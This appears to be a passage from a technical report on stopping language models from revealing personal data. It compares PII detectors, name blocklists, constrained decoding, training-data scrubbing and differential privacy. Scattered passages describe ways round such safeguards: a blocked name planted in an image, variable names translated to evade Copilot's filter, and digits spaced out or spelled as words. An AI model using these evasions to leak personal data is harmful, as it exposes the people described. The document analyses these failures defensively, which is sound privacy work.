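Uppala also compared Privacy Filter with Presidio, a general GLiNER model and GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024 that received written instructions to list all personal data. These are the exact-span F1 scores on English text:

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI4Privacy (PII-Masking-300k) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
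| Medical (SPY) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| Financial | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |

On medical text, the filter's recall was 0.818, so it caught most of the personal data. Its low F1 score of 0.464 comes from a precision of 0.324, which is low partly because SPY counts only the author's own data. On financial text, the F1 score was higher, but recall was 0.490, so the filter missed about half the personal data. It was fairly good at marking formatted account numbers there but missed details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits. Comparing only the F1 scores would therefore mislead a buyer about which kind of text the filter protects better.

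Recall falls further if the customer's definition of sensitive data is broader than the filter's. Priyadarshini and Ghanem built synthetic financial and medical collections with definitions specific to each field. Privacy Filter found 27.0% of the sensitive items in the financial collection and 20.6% in the medical one. Their own system looks up written definitions and passes them to a general language model. With the best of ten models, it found 80.1% and 76.1%, though with lower precision. It is also much slower, with one typical model taking about five seconds per text.

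Training on a customer's own text also helps. In Uppala's tests on AI4Privacy, a smaller language model trained on about 500 labelled examples outperformed Privacy Filter without such training. On medical text, about 1,000 examples were enough to do the same.

The worst published results are for names in non-Latin scripts. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.038 for Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 for Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic. These scores are close to complete failure, but the test covered only people's names in news and encyclopaedic text. Many of the names presumably belonged to public figures, whom the filter should leave alone, and even in English the filter scored only 0.397. De Bourcy and colleagues tested all categories in synthetic personal text, which is more like a customer's records, and found 85.6% recall in Arabic and 89.0% in Russian. The filter is therefore probably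 usable in these scripts but weaker than in English. A customer with Farsi or Ukrainian users would need a separate test.

The filter has trouble with some English text too. De Bourcy and colleagues measured a recall of only 41.4% for addresses, even when an explanation came just before the address. Overall recall was 67.4% when they wrote digits as words and 63.1% when they used unusual spacing. For email and web addresses with "[dot]" in place of the full stop, recall was 97.6%. The filter therefore often misses text like the clinic's number written in words, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

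### Setting the false alarms first

A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure is of little use without the false alarm rate. Benchmarks full of personal data are poorly suited to measuring false alarms, because most real conversations contain no personal data.

Hsu and Berlin therefore began with 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection that chatbot users had agreed to share. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations, then measured recall on benchmarks at that threshold. The table gives the results on a newer AI4Privacy collection, using Cisco's labels. Dashes mark categories they could not compare fairly.

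| Category | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Phone number | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| Card number | 0.976 | 0.685 | 0.568 | – |
| Social security number | 0.923 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Tax number | 0.854 | 0.637 | 0.395 | – |

Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons across two benchmarks. Cisco wrote the labels for these comparisons and trained its detector on text labelled the same way, which gives it an advantage, but it still led in nine comparisons under the benchmarks' original labels. It found all the English card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels included, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

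Raising the limit on false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5% increased Cisco's recall for phone numbers from 90.4% to 99.1%. This test method is the most useful of those described here for a buyer, because it measures both false alarms and missed personal data at a setting someone could actually deploy. Its main weakness is that it measures false alarms on real conversations but recall on synthetic sentences, so recall on real conversations might be quite different.

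The 0.1% limit also applies to each category separately. A service that uses all 12 of Cisco's categories could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations, if no conversation had false alarms in more than one category.

### A million answers a day

Suppose a service sends N answers a day, a share q of them contain personal data that the restriction forbids, and the filter has recall R and false-positive rate F, both measured per answer. Then:

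leaks per day = N × q × (1 − R)

harmless answers stopped per day = N × (1 − q) × F

If 1,000 of a million answers contain forbidden personal data, a filter with 98% recall, as in OpenAI's benchmark result, lets 20 of them through. A filter with 82% recall, as Uppala measured on medical text, lets 180 through. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a filter also stops about 999 of the 999,000 harmless answers. Even at 98% recall, it correctly stops only 980 answers, so roughly half of its alarms are false. If the false-positive rate were 1.2%, it would wrongly stop nearly 12,000 answers.

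These figures are optimistic because benchmarks measure recall per token or per item, not per answer. Suppose each of the 1,000 answers contains a name, an address and a phone number, and the filter misses each independently. At 98% recall per item, it catches all three in 0.98³ = 94.1% of answers, so about 59 answers leak at least one item. At 82%, about 449 do. In practice, misses probably cluster in difficult texts, which would somewhat reduce the number of leaking answers in both cases.

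If a vendor quotes only 98% recall, the buyer cannot calculate the number of leaks without also knowing how many answers contain personal data. If 10,000 of the million daily answers contained personal data instead of 1,000, the filter would let through 200 instead of 20. The clinic's limit of one leak per 100,000 conversations would allow ten in a million.

### Blocking particular names

A vendor can also give a filter a fixed list of names. This seems like an easy response when someone complains that a chatbot is spreading false or private information about them, because the filter only has to compare strings.

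In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it would not write "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that it replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the same thing happened when users included the name anywhere in a prompt or asked about the law professors Jonathan Zittrain or Jonathan Turley.

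Some users guessed that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had asked OpenAI to remove him, which he denied. ZME Science notes that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" freely but crashed when it began to write "David Mayer". A filter that checks for exact strings from a list would behave this way, because it would miss any unlisted name for the same person.

The block also affected everyone else called David Mayer. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, and ChatGPT would not acknowledge the new name. A person with that name could have had trouble getting help with a CV or letter that included it. Adding a birthplace or occupation to the rule would spare most other people with the name, but the filter would then have to identify which David Mayer a sentence is about.

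OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and a report in the AI Incident Database describes the block as resolved. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names, including Zittrain's and Turley's, still triggered the error after that fix, and that OpenAI would not explain why. The error message revealed which names were on the list and drew far more attention to them.

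A name block can also give strangers a way to disrupt the service. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, describes how the prompt engineer Riley Goodside put "David Mayer" into an image in barely legible type. When ChatGPT read the image, the name could end the session. Anyone who can put a blocked name on a web page might be able to stop ChatGPT from discussing it.

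## Blocking forbidden text while the model writes

Constrained decoding applies rules while the model writes, whereas a filter checks text the model has already written. Before each token, the software removes the options that would break a rule, and the model picks from the rest. If a program can tell from the text alone whether a rule is broken, this makes it impossible, not just unlikely, for the model to output a forbidden string. The software needs the model's token scores, so customers can use constrained decoding only if they run the model themselves or their provider offers it.

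### Setting a token's probability to zero

Before each token, a program called a checker sorts the vocabulary into allowed and forbidden tokens, given the text so far. The software then changes the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the resulting probabilities, where zᵢ is the model's score for token i and A is the set of allowed tokens:

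qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), summing over j in A, if i is in A

qᵢ = 0 otherwise

A score of minus infinity gives a token a probability of exactly zero, whereas refusal training only lowers the score. Suppose the model has written "123-45-678" and gives 90% probability to tokens that begin with a digit, 5% to a full stop, 3% to a space and 2% to a hyphen. If the checker forbids those that begin with a digit, the other three rise to 50%, 30% and 20%. The model then cannot produce a digit at that point, whatever the prompt and however many times someone tries.

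*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) defines what a correct checker does. It calls a text viable if some continuation turns the text into a permitted output. A checker is sound if every token it allows after a viable text keeps the text viable, and complete if it allows every such token. An unsound checker can let forbidden text through, while an incomplete one blocks harmless text. A useful service needs more than soundness, since a checker that forbids every token is sound.

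If the checker is sound, no finished output can contain a forbidden string, whatever the prompt or what the model has memorised. This guarantee covers only the output channels the checker controls, which may not include the reasoning trace. It also does not ensure that the text is correct or that the model ever finishes it (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*).

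### An automaton for one pattern

A vendor can use a finite automaton to forbid the usual format of a US social security number, ddd-dd-dddd, where d is any digit. The automaton reads one character at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Here the state is how many characters of the pattern the most recent text matches. Three digits lead to state 3, a hyphen after them to state 4, and so on up to state 10, where only the last digit is missing. A letter or a space leads back to state 0. When the automaton is in state 10, the checker forbids any digit.

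The automaton must also handle overlapping matches. In state 3, a fourth digit leaves it in state 3, because the last three characters are still digits. If it went back to state 0, it would miss the number in "5123-45-6789". For the same reason, a hyphen in state 10 leads to state 4, since the last three digits and the hyphen could start another number.

A token can contain several characters and cross the boundaries of the pattern. The checker therefore runs every character of a candidate token through the automaton, starting from the current state. After "My number is 123-45-67", the automaton is in state 9:

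| Candidate token | States | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 10 | Allowed |
| 89 | 10, then the complete pattern | Forbidden |
| 89. | 10, then the complete pattern | Forbidden |
| 8-9 | 10, 4, 5 | Allowed |
| and | 0, 0, 0 | Allowed |

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, show how to prepare this in advance for any rule that a finite automaton can express. They build a second automaton that converts tokens into characters and join it to the first, so each token becomes a single move between states. With 11 states and 100,000 tokens, the checker would need a table of 1.1 million entries. The method also covers the many ways to split the same text into tokens, so a number written as "123", "-45" and "-678" leads to the same state as the same number written digit by digit.

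The automaton keeps its state from one token to the next, so it detects a number split between two chunks, which a filter on streamed text can miss. The model always has a permitted next token, because it can write a space or end the answer. For this one pattern, the checker is sound and complete.

It still protects the number poorly because the checker blocks only the last character. By then, the user may already have eight of the nine digits, leaving only ten possible numbers. A stricter rule could forbid "ddd-dd-", which would stop the model after five digits. Alternatively, the software could hold back the text and, if the model completes the pattern, return to the start of the number and make the model write something else.

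### Nine digits without hyphens

People also write social security numbers without hyphens, so the vendor might add a rule against nine digits in a row. The two rules treat the following texts differently:

| Text | Rule against ddd-dd-dddd | Rule against nine digits in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her number is 123-45-6789. | Blocks | Allows |
| Her number is 123456789. | Allows | Blocks |
| Light travels 299792458 metres per second. | Allows | Blocks |
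| The book's ISBN is 9780306406157. | Allows | Blocks |
| Her number is 123 45 6789. | Allows | Allows |
| One two three, four five, six seven eight nine. | Allows | Allows |

The wider rule, which blocks any nine digits in a row, also blocks the speed of light and the ISBN of a book. The model can still output a social security number by putting spaces between the digits or writing them as words. If the vendor extends the rule to ignore spaces, it also blocks "rooms 101 102 103". A rule against number words would need a list of those words for every language, and it would stop the model from counting to nine in words.

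Gaps like these can matter more with constrained decoding than with a filter, because a filter that blocks a message ends the attempt, while a mask makes the model continue with the next most likely text. In the example above, the mask raised the probability of a space after "123-45-678" from 3% to 30%. If the model writes the space and then a 9, the user has the whole number and the output complies with both rules.

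### Blocklists of training text

Vendors can also forbid specific strings instead of formats. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree decoding, a method that applies this to a model's own training text. Before the model writes a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list. If so, it removes the token and the model picks another. The list is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that is not stored.

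Storing every ten-token sequence in the 800-gigabyte Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only repeated sequences reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes. The experiments used a list of only those sequences that occurred at least ten times. This threshold suits famous texts better than personal data, since a private person's phone number may appear on a single page. A phone number also usually takes fewer than ten tokens, so the stored sequences include some of the words around it, and the list would not block the same number in a new sentence.

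MemFree blocked exact copies, but the models still produced close ones. They misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorised text. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers. The researchers also got around a similar filter in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which blocked suggestions that matched public code. When they translated the variable names in a prompt into French, Copilot wrote a well-known function that it had not completed before. *SCOPE* (2025), which uses MemFree as a comparison, also describes its weakness to paraphrases and minor edits.

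Later methods try to limit copying without a list of strings. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run two models together: a capable "risky" one, and a "safe" one that has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software combines their predictions:

p(v) ∝ p_safe(v)^w × p_risky(v)^(1 − w)

The weight w rises towards 1 when the models disagree by more than the operator allows. The method measures disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The divergence between the combined model and the safe one cannot exceed a budget K over a whole answer.

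He and colleagues tested six pairs of models, each with a risky and a safe model, on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They counted protection as high if a method closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. Their method, Anchored Decoding, reached this level with all six pairs, and MemFree reached it with one. For the one pair where they report speed, Anchored Decoding made the risky model about 1.1 times slower.

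The guarantee is much weaker for a phone number than for a novel. If the safe model has never seen the number, it might give those ten digits a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Raising that to certainty uses ln(10¹⁰) ≈ 23 units of the budget. The smallest budget in the experiments was 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, or K = 20, and the guarantee alone would still allow the number to appear with a probability of about 88%. He and colleagues also derive a worst-case version, in which no string can become more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. This would lower the limit to about 5%. Actual leakage might be far lower, but nobody tested it. Openly licensed text can also contain personal data.

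### Describing a word without using it

A model can convey a fact without using any of the words on a blocklist. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Say It!* with Taboo, a party game in which one player describes a target word without using certain related words and another guesses it. They used 194 Italian cards and two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and ran the OpenAI model with and without reasoning. They either told the models which words to avoid or masked those words and others with the same stem.

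With instructions alone, 1% to 16% of the descriptions contained a forbidden word, depending on the model, but none did with a mask prepared in advance. In a second version, the software checked each completed word and went back if it was forbidden. One of the three set-ups still produced a forbidden word in 1% of descriptions. The method should make this impossible, so the code probably had a gap.

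People who read the descriptions guessed the target word in 38% of cases with masking and 23% with instructions alone. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 63 descriptions and 15 of 64, so the difference could be chance, but the mask did not hide what the model was describing. The models were trying to help the reader guess, so the game is more like an attacker asking for hints than an ordinary conversation. The mask did not cover the target word itself, and gpt-oss-20b without reasoning wrote that word in 17.5% of the masked descriptions.

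The advance mask also removed many harmless words. One card's list included the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including the start of unrelated words such as "permitting". A blocklist of personal names would also block harmless words if it included a surname like Park or Young.

Software can enforce rules about meaning where meaning has an exact definition, as it does in program code but not in a phrase like "identifies a patient". *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such enforcement with a rule that the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the checker forbids a plus sign, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another 2, because the model could still write "1+221". Even for code, no program can decide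 for every such rule whether a partial text can still be completed in a way that satisfies it, so ChopChop relies on approximations.

### Allowing only listed outputs

A checker can also enforce a list of permitted outputs, such as the dental clinic's 60 approved sentences. At each step, it allows only tokens that continue a sentence on the list, so the model can't output paraphrases or near-copies of forbidden text either.

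Masking one token at a time can make the model choose the wrong sentence. Suppose the clinic's assistant may write only "Your appointment is confirmed" or "You have no appointment". The model gives "Your" a probability of 0.6 and "You" 0.1. After "Your", it gives the rest of the approved sentence only 0.01, because other continuations are much more likely. After "You", it gives the rest 0.5. The whole sentences therefore have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.05, so a choice between them based on these probabilities would produce "You have no appointment" 89% of the time. But the mask checks only whether the next token is allowed, so the model picks "Your" 86% of the time and must then confirm an appointment that may not exist. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking and true conditioning can differ in this way. To avoid this, the software would have to weight each token by the probability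 that the model goes on to complete a permitted output.

A list of permitted answers also limits how much information an answer can carry. A choice among N outputs carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four permitted answers therefore carry at most two bits. A ten-digit phone number needs log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits, so one of four answers cannot convey it, regardless of what data the model has. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in a Microsoft research system, where a separate model reads confidential or untrusted documents and can reply only in a fixed format. The paper ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from one bit for a yes-or-no value to no fixed limit for free text.

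Even a one-bit answer can reveal too much. If someone asks whether Dana Whitlock is a patient at an HIV clinic, "yes" reveals her diagnosis. Repeated answers can reveal more, since k answers from a list of N options carry up to k × log₂ N bits. An attacker who can make the model encode a phone number in its choices needs only 17 answers from a list of four. If the clinic allows each user 50 messages, as in its longer rule, the answers could carry up to 100 bits, enough for three phone numbers.

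If parts of the approved sentences can vary, the model can output many more messages than there are sentences. Suppose each of the clinic's 60 sentences could contain any of 365 dates, 20 times of day and three branches. That makes about 1.3 million possible messages, or 20.3 bits each, so two messages could encode a phone number. The clinic could prevent this by allowing only the dates and times in the logged-in patient's own record. Zhang and colleagues built a similar checker for code. As the model writes a program, the checker updates the list of names that exist at that point in the program and allows no others. This reduced output speed by an average of 17.3% compared with unconstrained decoding.

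A rule that blocks only the secret itself can still let it leak, because answers that do not contain the secret can reveal it statistically. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) tests this with four-digit PINs by comparing how probable the model's outputs would be under each of the 10,000 candidates. This method identified four of six PINs with Qwen3-8B, one of six with Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six with OLMo-2-7B. An attacker would need a copy of the same model, because scoring the outputs with a different one was much less effective.

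### Free text inside a fixed format

Many services require the model to fill in a form for other software to read. A booking form might have a status with four possible values, a branch with three, and a note. The status and branch together allow 12 combinations, so they can carry at most about 3.6 bits of information. But if the note accepts any text, the model can write Whitlock's phone number there and the output will still fit the format.

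Zhang and colleagues measure this freedom by counting the allowed tokens at each step and adding up the base-2 logarithms of those counts. Fixed text contributes nothing. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token of unrestricted text contributes 17 bits, so two tokens of the note can hold as much information as a phone number. Fields that sound narrow can allow almost as much. In one of their examples, a field for a variable name allowed 32,451 first tokens, or about 15 bits.

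Developers usually define such forms in JSON Schema, a language with a "format" keyword for fields such as dates and email addresses. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for constrained decoding, notes that under the current standard, software should ignore this keyword by default. A field declared as a date may therefore accept any text.

### Proving that the checker is correct

A checker for a single pattern is simple, but formats with nested parts need a grammar, a set of rules that can refer to one another. The checker also has to decide which tokens in the whole vocabulary are allowed within milliseconds, so developers use elaborate shortcuts. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) compared their tool, GreatGramma, with three others on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. XGrammar could not process the Java grammar and either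 crashed or ran forever on the other two. SynCode wrongly blocked valid tokens for Go. Outlines took between 3 and 15 seconds per token, while GreatGramma took 5 to 32 milliseconds. Speed is now less of a problem, as *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method almost as fast as unconstrained decoding.

For an output restriction, allowing forbidden text is a worse error than blocking permitted text. *DConstrain* (2026) reports 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted a complete text that violated the schema, and its limited search may have missed others. One of these schemas requires a value to match exactly one of five types, including "integer" and "number". A whole number matches both, so it should fail. A mistake like this can arise when software translates the customer's rule into a grammar, and even a perfect mask would then enforce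 the wrong rule.

In November 2026, Bhat and colleagues released a proof that a corrected version of GreatGramma's checker is sound and complete. They wrote it in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Let L be the set of permitted outputs, and let text(w) be the characters that a sequence of tokens w spells out. For every viable sequence w and every token v:

the checker allows v after w exactly when text(w v u) is in L for some further tokens u

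the checker allows the answer to end after w exactly when text(w) is in L

The theorem depends on assumptions about the vocabulary, the lexer, which groups characters into units such as numbers, and the parser, which checks the order of those units:

- Every single character is also a token.
- The lexer never recognises an empty unit.
- The lexer and parser have no dead states, from which they could never reach a permitted output.
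- Some whitespace character always ends the unit before it, and the parser ignores it. Languages in which spacing matters, such as Python, may not satisfy this.

While working on the proof, the team found a bug in the published design. GreatGramma allowed the output to end whenever its lexer was in the start state. This is correct at the beginning, but some automata return to that state partway through a unit. Suppose the permitted outputs are "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. After "ab", the automaton is back in the start state, so the checker would let the model stop even though "ab" is not permitted. The team fixed this by adding a separate start state. Park and D'Antoni, who worked on both papers, had tested the original heavily without finding the bug.

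The proof applies to a version of the checker that the team wrote for clarity, in which one step can take exponential time. It does not cover the faster engines that many services use. Each new grammar also needs its own proof that it meets the theorem's assumptions, and the team provided one for a small language similar to JSON. The theorem takes the lexer and parser as given, so it would not catch an error in translating the customer's rule into a grammar. It also cannot show whether a vendor's live service runs the checker.

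## Keeping personal data out of the trained model

A vendor can also train the model so that it memorises no personal data. This deals only with memorised text, not with personal data in the context or details the model invents. But where it works, it covers every format and output channel. A model that never learned Dana Whitlock's number can't spell it out in words or write it into a log, except by guessing.

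### Removing repeated text

A model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, cite research in which the frequency of a passage in the model's output grew faster than its number of copies in training, so a passage with ten copies came out more than ten times as often as a passage with one. Developers therefore deduplicate the training data by finding long strings that two documents share exactly and deleting the string from one of them.

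If forty websites copy a club newsletter that contains Whitlock's phone number, deduplication could reduce them to one copy. It works less well on reworded copies, which Saha and Sinha describe as a harder problem. A phone number is too short to count as a long string, so if forty pages each mention the number in a different sentence, all forty mentions stay.

After deduplication, a vendor can claim that no string above a certain length occurs twice in the training text. Anyone with access to the text could disprove this by finding a repeat. Even if the claim is true, the model may still reproduce the remaining copy, since models memorise some unique passages too.

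### Scrubbing with a detector

Scrubbing means running a detector over the training text and deleting or masking whatever it marks. The detector makes the same kinds of mistakes as in an output filter, but on far more text. Subramani and colleagues searched the whole Pile, 383 billion tokens, using patterns and rules because detectors based on trained models would have been too slow. Their detector for North American phone numbers without a country code marked 1.28 million strings. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that about 278,000 were real phone numbers. Scrubbing every match would have damaged about a million harmless strings, such as 2147483647, a common constant in computer programs that begins with a Dallas area code.

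The team did not measure how many real items the detectors missed. They estimated that the Pile contains at least 12.6 million genuine email addresses, so a scrubber that found 97% of them would still leave about 380,000 in the training text. Fixing a scrubbing miss means training the model again, whereas an output filter can still catch the address each time the model repeats it.

The standard early study of scrubbing is *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, by Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by training them further on comparatively small collections of court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They then tried to extract names and other personal data from the models, and found that scrubbing reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them. They cite a detector that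 found 97% of names in clinical records but only 80% of care unit numbers. Scrubbing also made the models noticeably worse at predicting new text.

Even a filter that caught every name and number would leave details that identify people when combined. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that gender, date of birth and postcode together identify 63% to 87% of the US population.

A vendor that says it scrubbed its training data should also report the recall measured on that data, meaning the share of personal data that the scrubbing caught. A buyer could test this by having people read a random sample of the scrubbed text. If the vendor claims that the training data contains no personal data at all, a single missed address is enough to disprove it.

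### Leaving out whole sources

Developers can avoid relying on a detector by leaving out a whole source, such as a customer database, a people-search site or all user conversations. If training used nothing from the dental clinic's patient file and nothing derived from it, the model can't have memorised the file, because it would be the same whatever the file contained.

Leaving out a source allows a stronger claim than scrubbing does, but the claim covers only that source, not all of a person's data. If Whitlock's number is in both the patient file and the newsletter, leaving out the file still leaves the number in the newsletter. "Derived" also has to include emails that quote a record and practice examples that another model wrote from the file. The developer also loses everything useful in the source.

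Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a source was excluded from training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles created after 2020 as text that the open model GPT-J was not trained on, because GPT-J's training text is public and contains nothing from after that year. With a closed model, the buyer depends on the vendor's records of what went into training. Finding one document from the excluded source in the training text would disprove the claim that it was excluded. So would getting the model to complete a record that appears only in that source, so some customers plant test strings in their data.

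### Limiting what one piece of text can change

Differential privacy lets a developer train on a source while limiting how much any single part of it can affect the model. Let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one unit. Then for every set O of possible outcomes:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how many times more likely an outcome can become when one unit is included. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance on top of that limit and should be close to zero. If both were zero, the unit would have no effect.

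The limit also applies to anything someone later computes from the model, including its answers to any prompt. Unlike a filter or a decoding rule, it holds even against attackers who have the weights.

To achieve this, developers change how the model learns. In ordinary training, the software computes for each example a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would make the example more probable. It then averages these over a batch of examples and applies the result. The private version first shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C, then adds random noise z to the sum. For a batch of L examples with shrunken gradients g₁ to g_L:

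update = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_L + z) / L

Google trained VaultGemma, released in September 2025, on batches of about 518,000 sequences and added noise with a typical size of 0.61 × C in any one direction. A single sequence can contribute at most C, not much more than the noise. A grammatical pattern that 10,000 sequences share can contribute up to 10,000 × C, so the model still learns it. Drawing each batch at random adds protection because nobody can tell which steps used a given sequence.

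### A phone number under the guarantee

VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose Whitlock's number occurs in exactly one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the number in a given answer. With the sequence included, the chance is at most about 7.5 in a billion (e² × 10⁻⁹ + δ).

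The limit remains useful even if someone tries many times. Over a million answers, a model trained without the sequence has at most a 0.1% chance of writing the number at least once. Training with the sequence raises that chance to at most 0.74%.

The protection weakens quickly if the number occurs in more than one unit. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, changing k units multiplies the limit by e^ε k times over, which gives e^(kε). The allowance δ grows too, to δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With VaultGemma's values, the limits for one answer are:

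| Sequences that contain the number | Factor e^(kε) | Highest possible probability, including δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 | 56 in a billion |
| 5 | 22,000 | 22 in a million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |

At ten sequences, the limit on the probability of a single answer is 49%, with 0.8 percentage points coming from δ and the rest from the first term. That is too high to be useful as a privacy promise. At eleven sequences, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing.

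These are upper limits, and real protection can be much better than the guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each occurred. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε of 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times per pass. The formula guarantees almost no protection at that number of copies. But the test used only five facts at each frequency, and a vendor that cites such measurements is not offering a proof of protection.

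### What counts as one unit

A phone number can easily appear in ten sequences. A long document is split across several sequences, so a number at both its top and bottom may appear in two. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training mix could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so a number on one short web page could be in the table's fourth row. Forty copies of the newsletter would put the number it contains far beyond the last row. Deduplication therefore matters even for a vendor that uses differential privacy.

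Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement *VaultGemma* that, as a result, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that it would be better to protect all of a user's data as a single unit where the developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

Differential privacy might still not protect the person a text describes. Lukas and colleagues point out that it hides who contributed a text, but not whom the text is about. If eight coworkers each write an email about Jane Doe's cancer, the guarantee protects each author's contribution, but the model may learn the diagnosis anyway.

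In the best-known result against the method, Lukas and colleagues found that GPT-2 models fine-tuned with differential privacy still leaked about 3% of the personal data. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The guarantee covered individual sentences, and names and addresses often recur in many sentences, which probably explains much of the leakage. Some of the names may also have been easy to guess.

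Finding Whitlock's number in an answer would therefore not refute a claim of differential privacy unless the tester also knew how many units contained it. If only one sequence contained the number and the model reliably produced it from a prompt that gave no clues, there would almost certainly be an error in the training code or the calculation of ε.

### What VaultGemma shows about the cost

According to Sinha and McKenna, the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start when it was released. It seems to have no successor yet, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in September 2026.

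To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. A continuation counted as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. The test found no memorisation in VaultGemma but some in every other Gemma model in the comparison. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but the test detects long copied passages, so it would miss a phone number that the model wrote in a new sentence.

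Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It also has only a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots.

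Private training can also lead a model to make more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles from titles, then used another model to split each article into single claims and check them against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, 39.5% and 50.4% were supported, respectively. When VaultGemma hadn't learned a fact, it often made a false claim instead of leaving the fact out. A privately trained model could therefore make it harder to meet a restriction that also covers invented statements about people, such as the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

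### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Vendors can largely avoid this drawback by using differential privacy only when they fine-tune an ordinary model on a customer's records. The guarantee covers those records but not the web pages used in the original training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Private fine-tuning can also teach the model very little. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, 37.7% of GPT-J's claims about new AI topics were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, up from 32.9%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6%, slightly below the starting share, at ε = 8. Knowledge from the original training seemed to survive. If a vendor fine-tunes a model to teach it about the customer's products, differential privacy may defeat the purpose. The loss may matter less if the aim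 is only to teach a tone or format, which thousands of examples share.

### Questions about an epsilon

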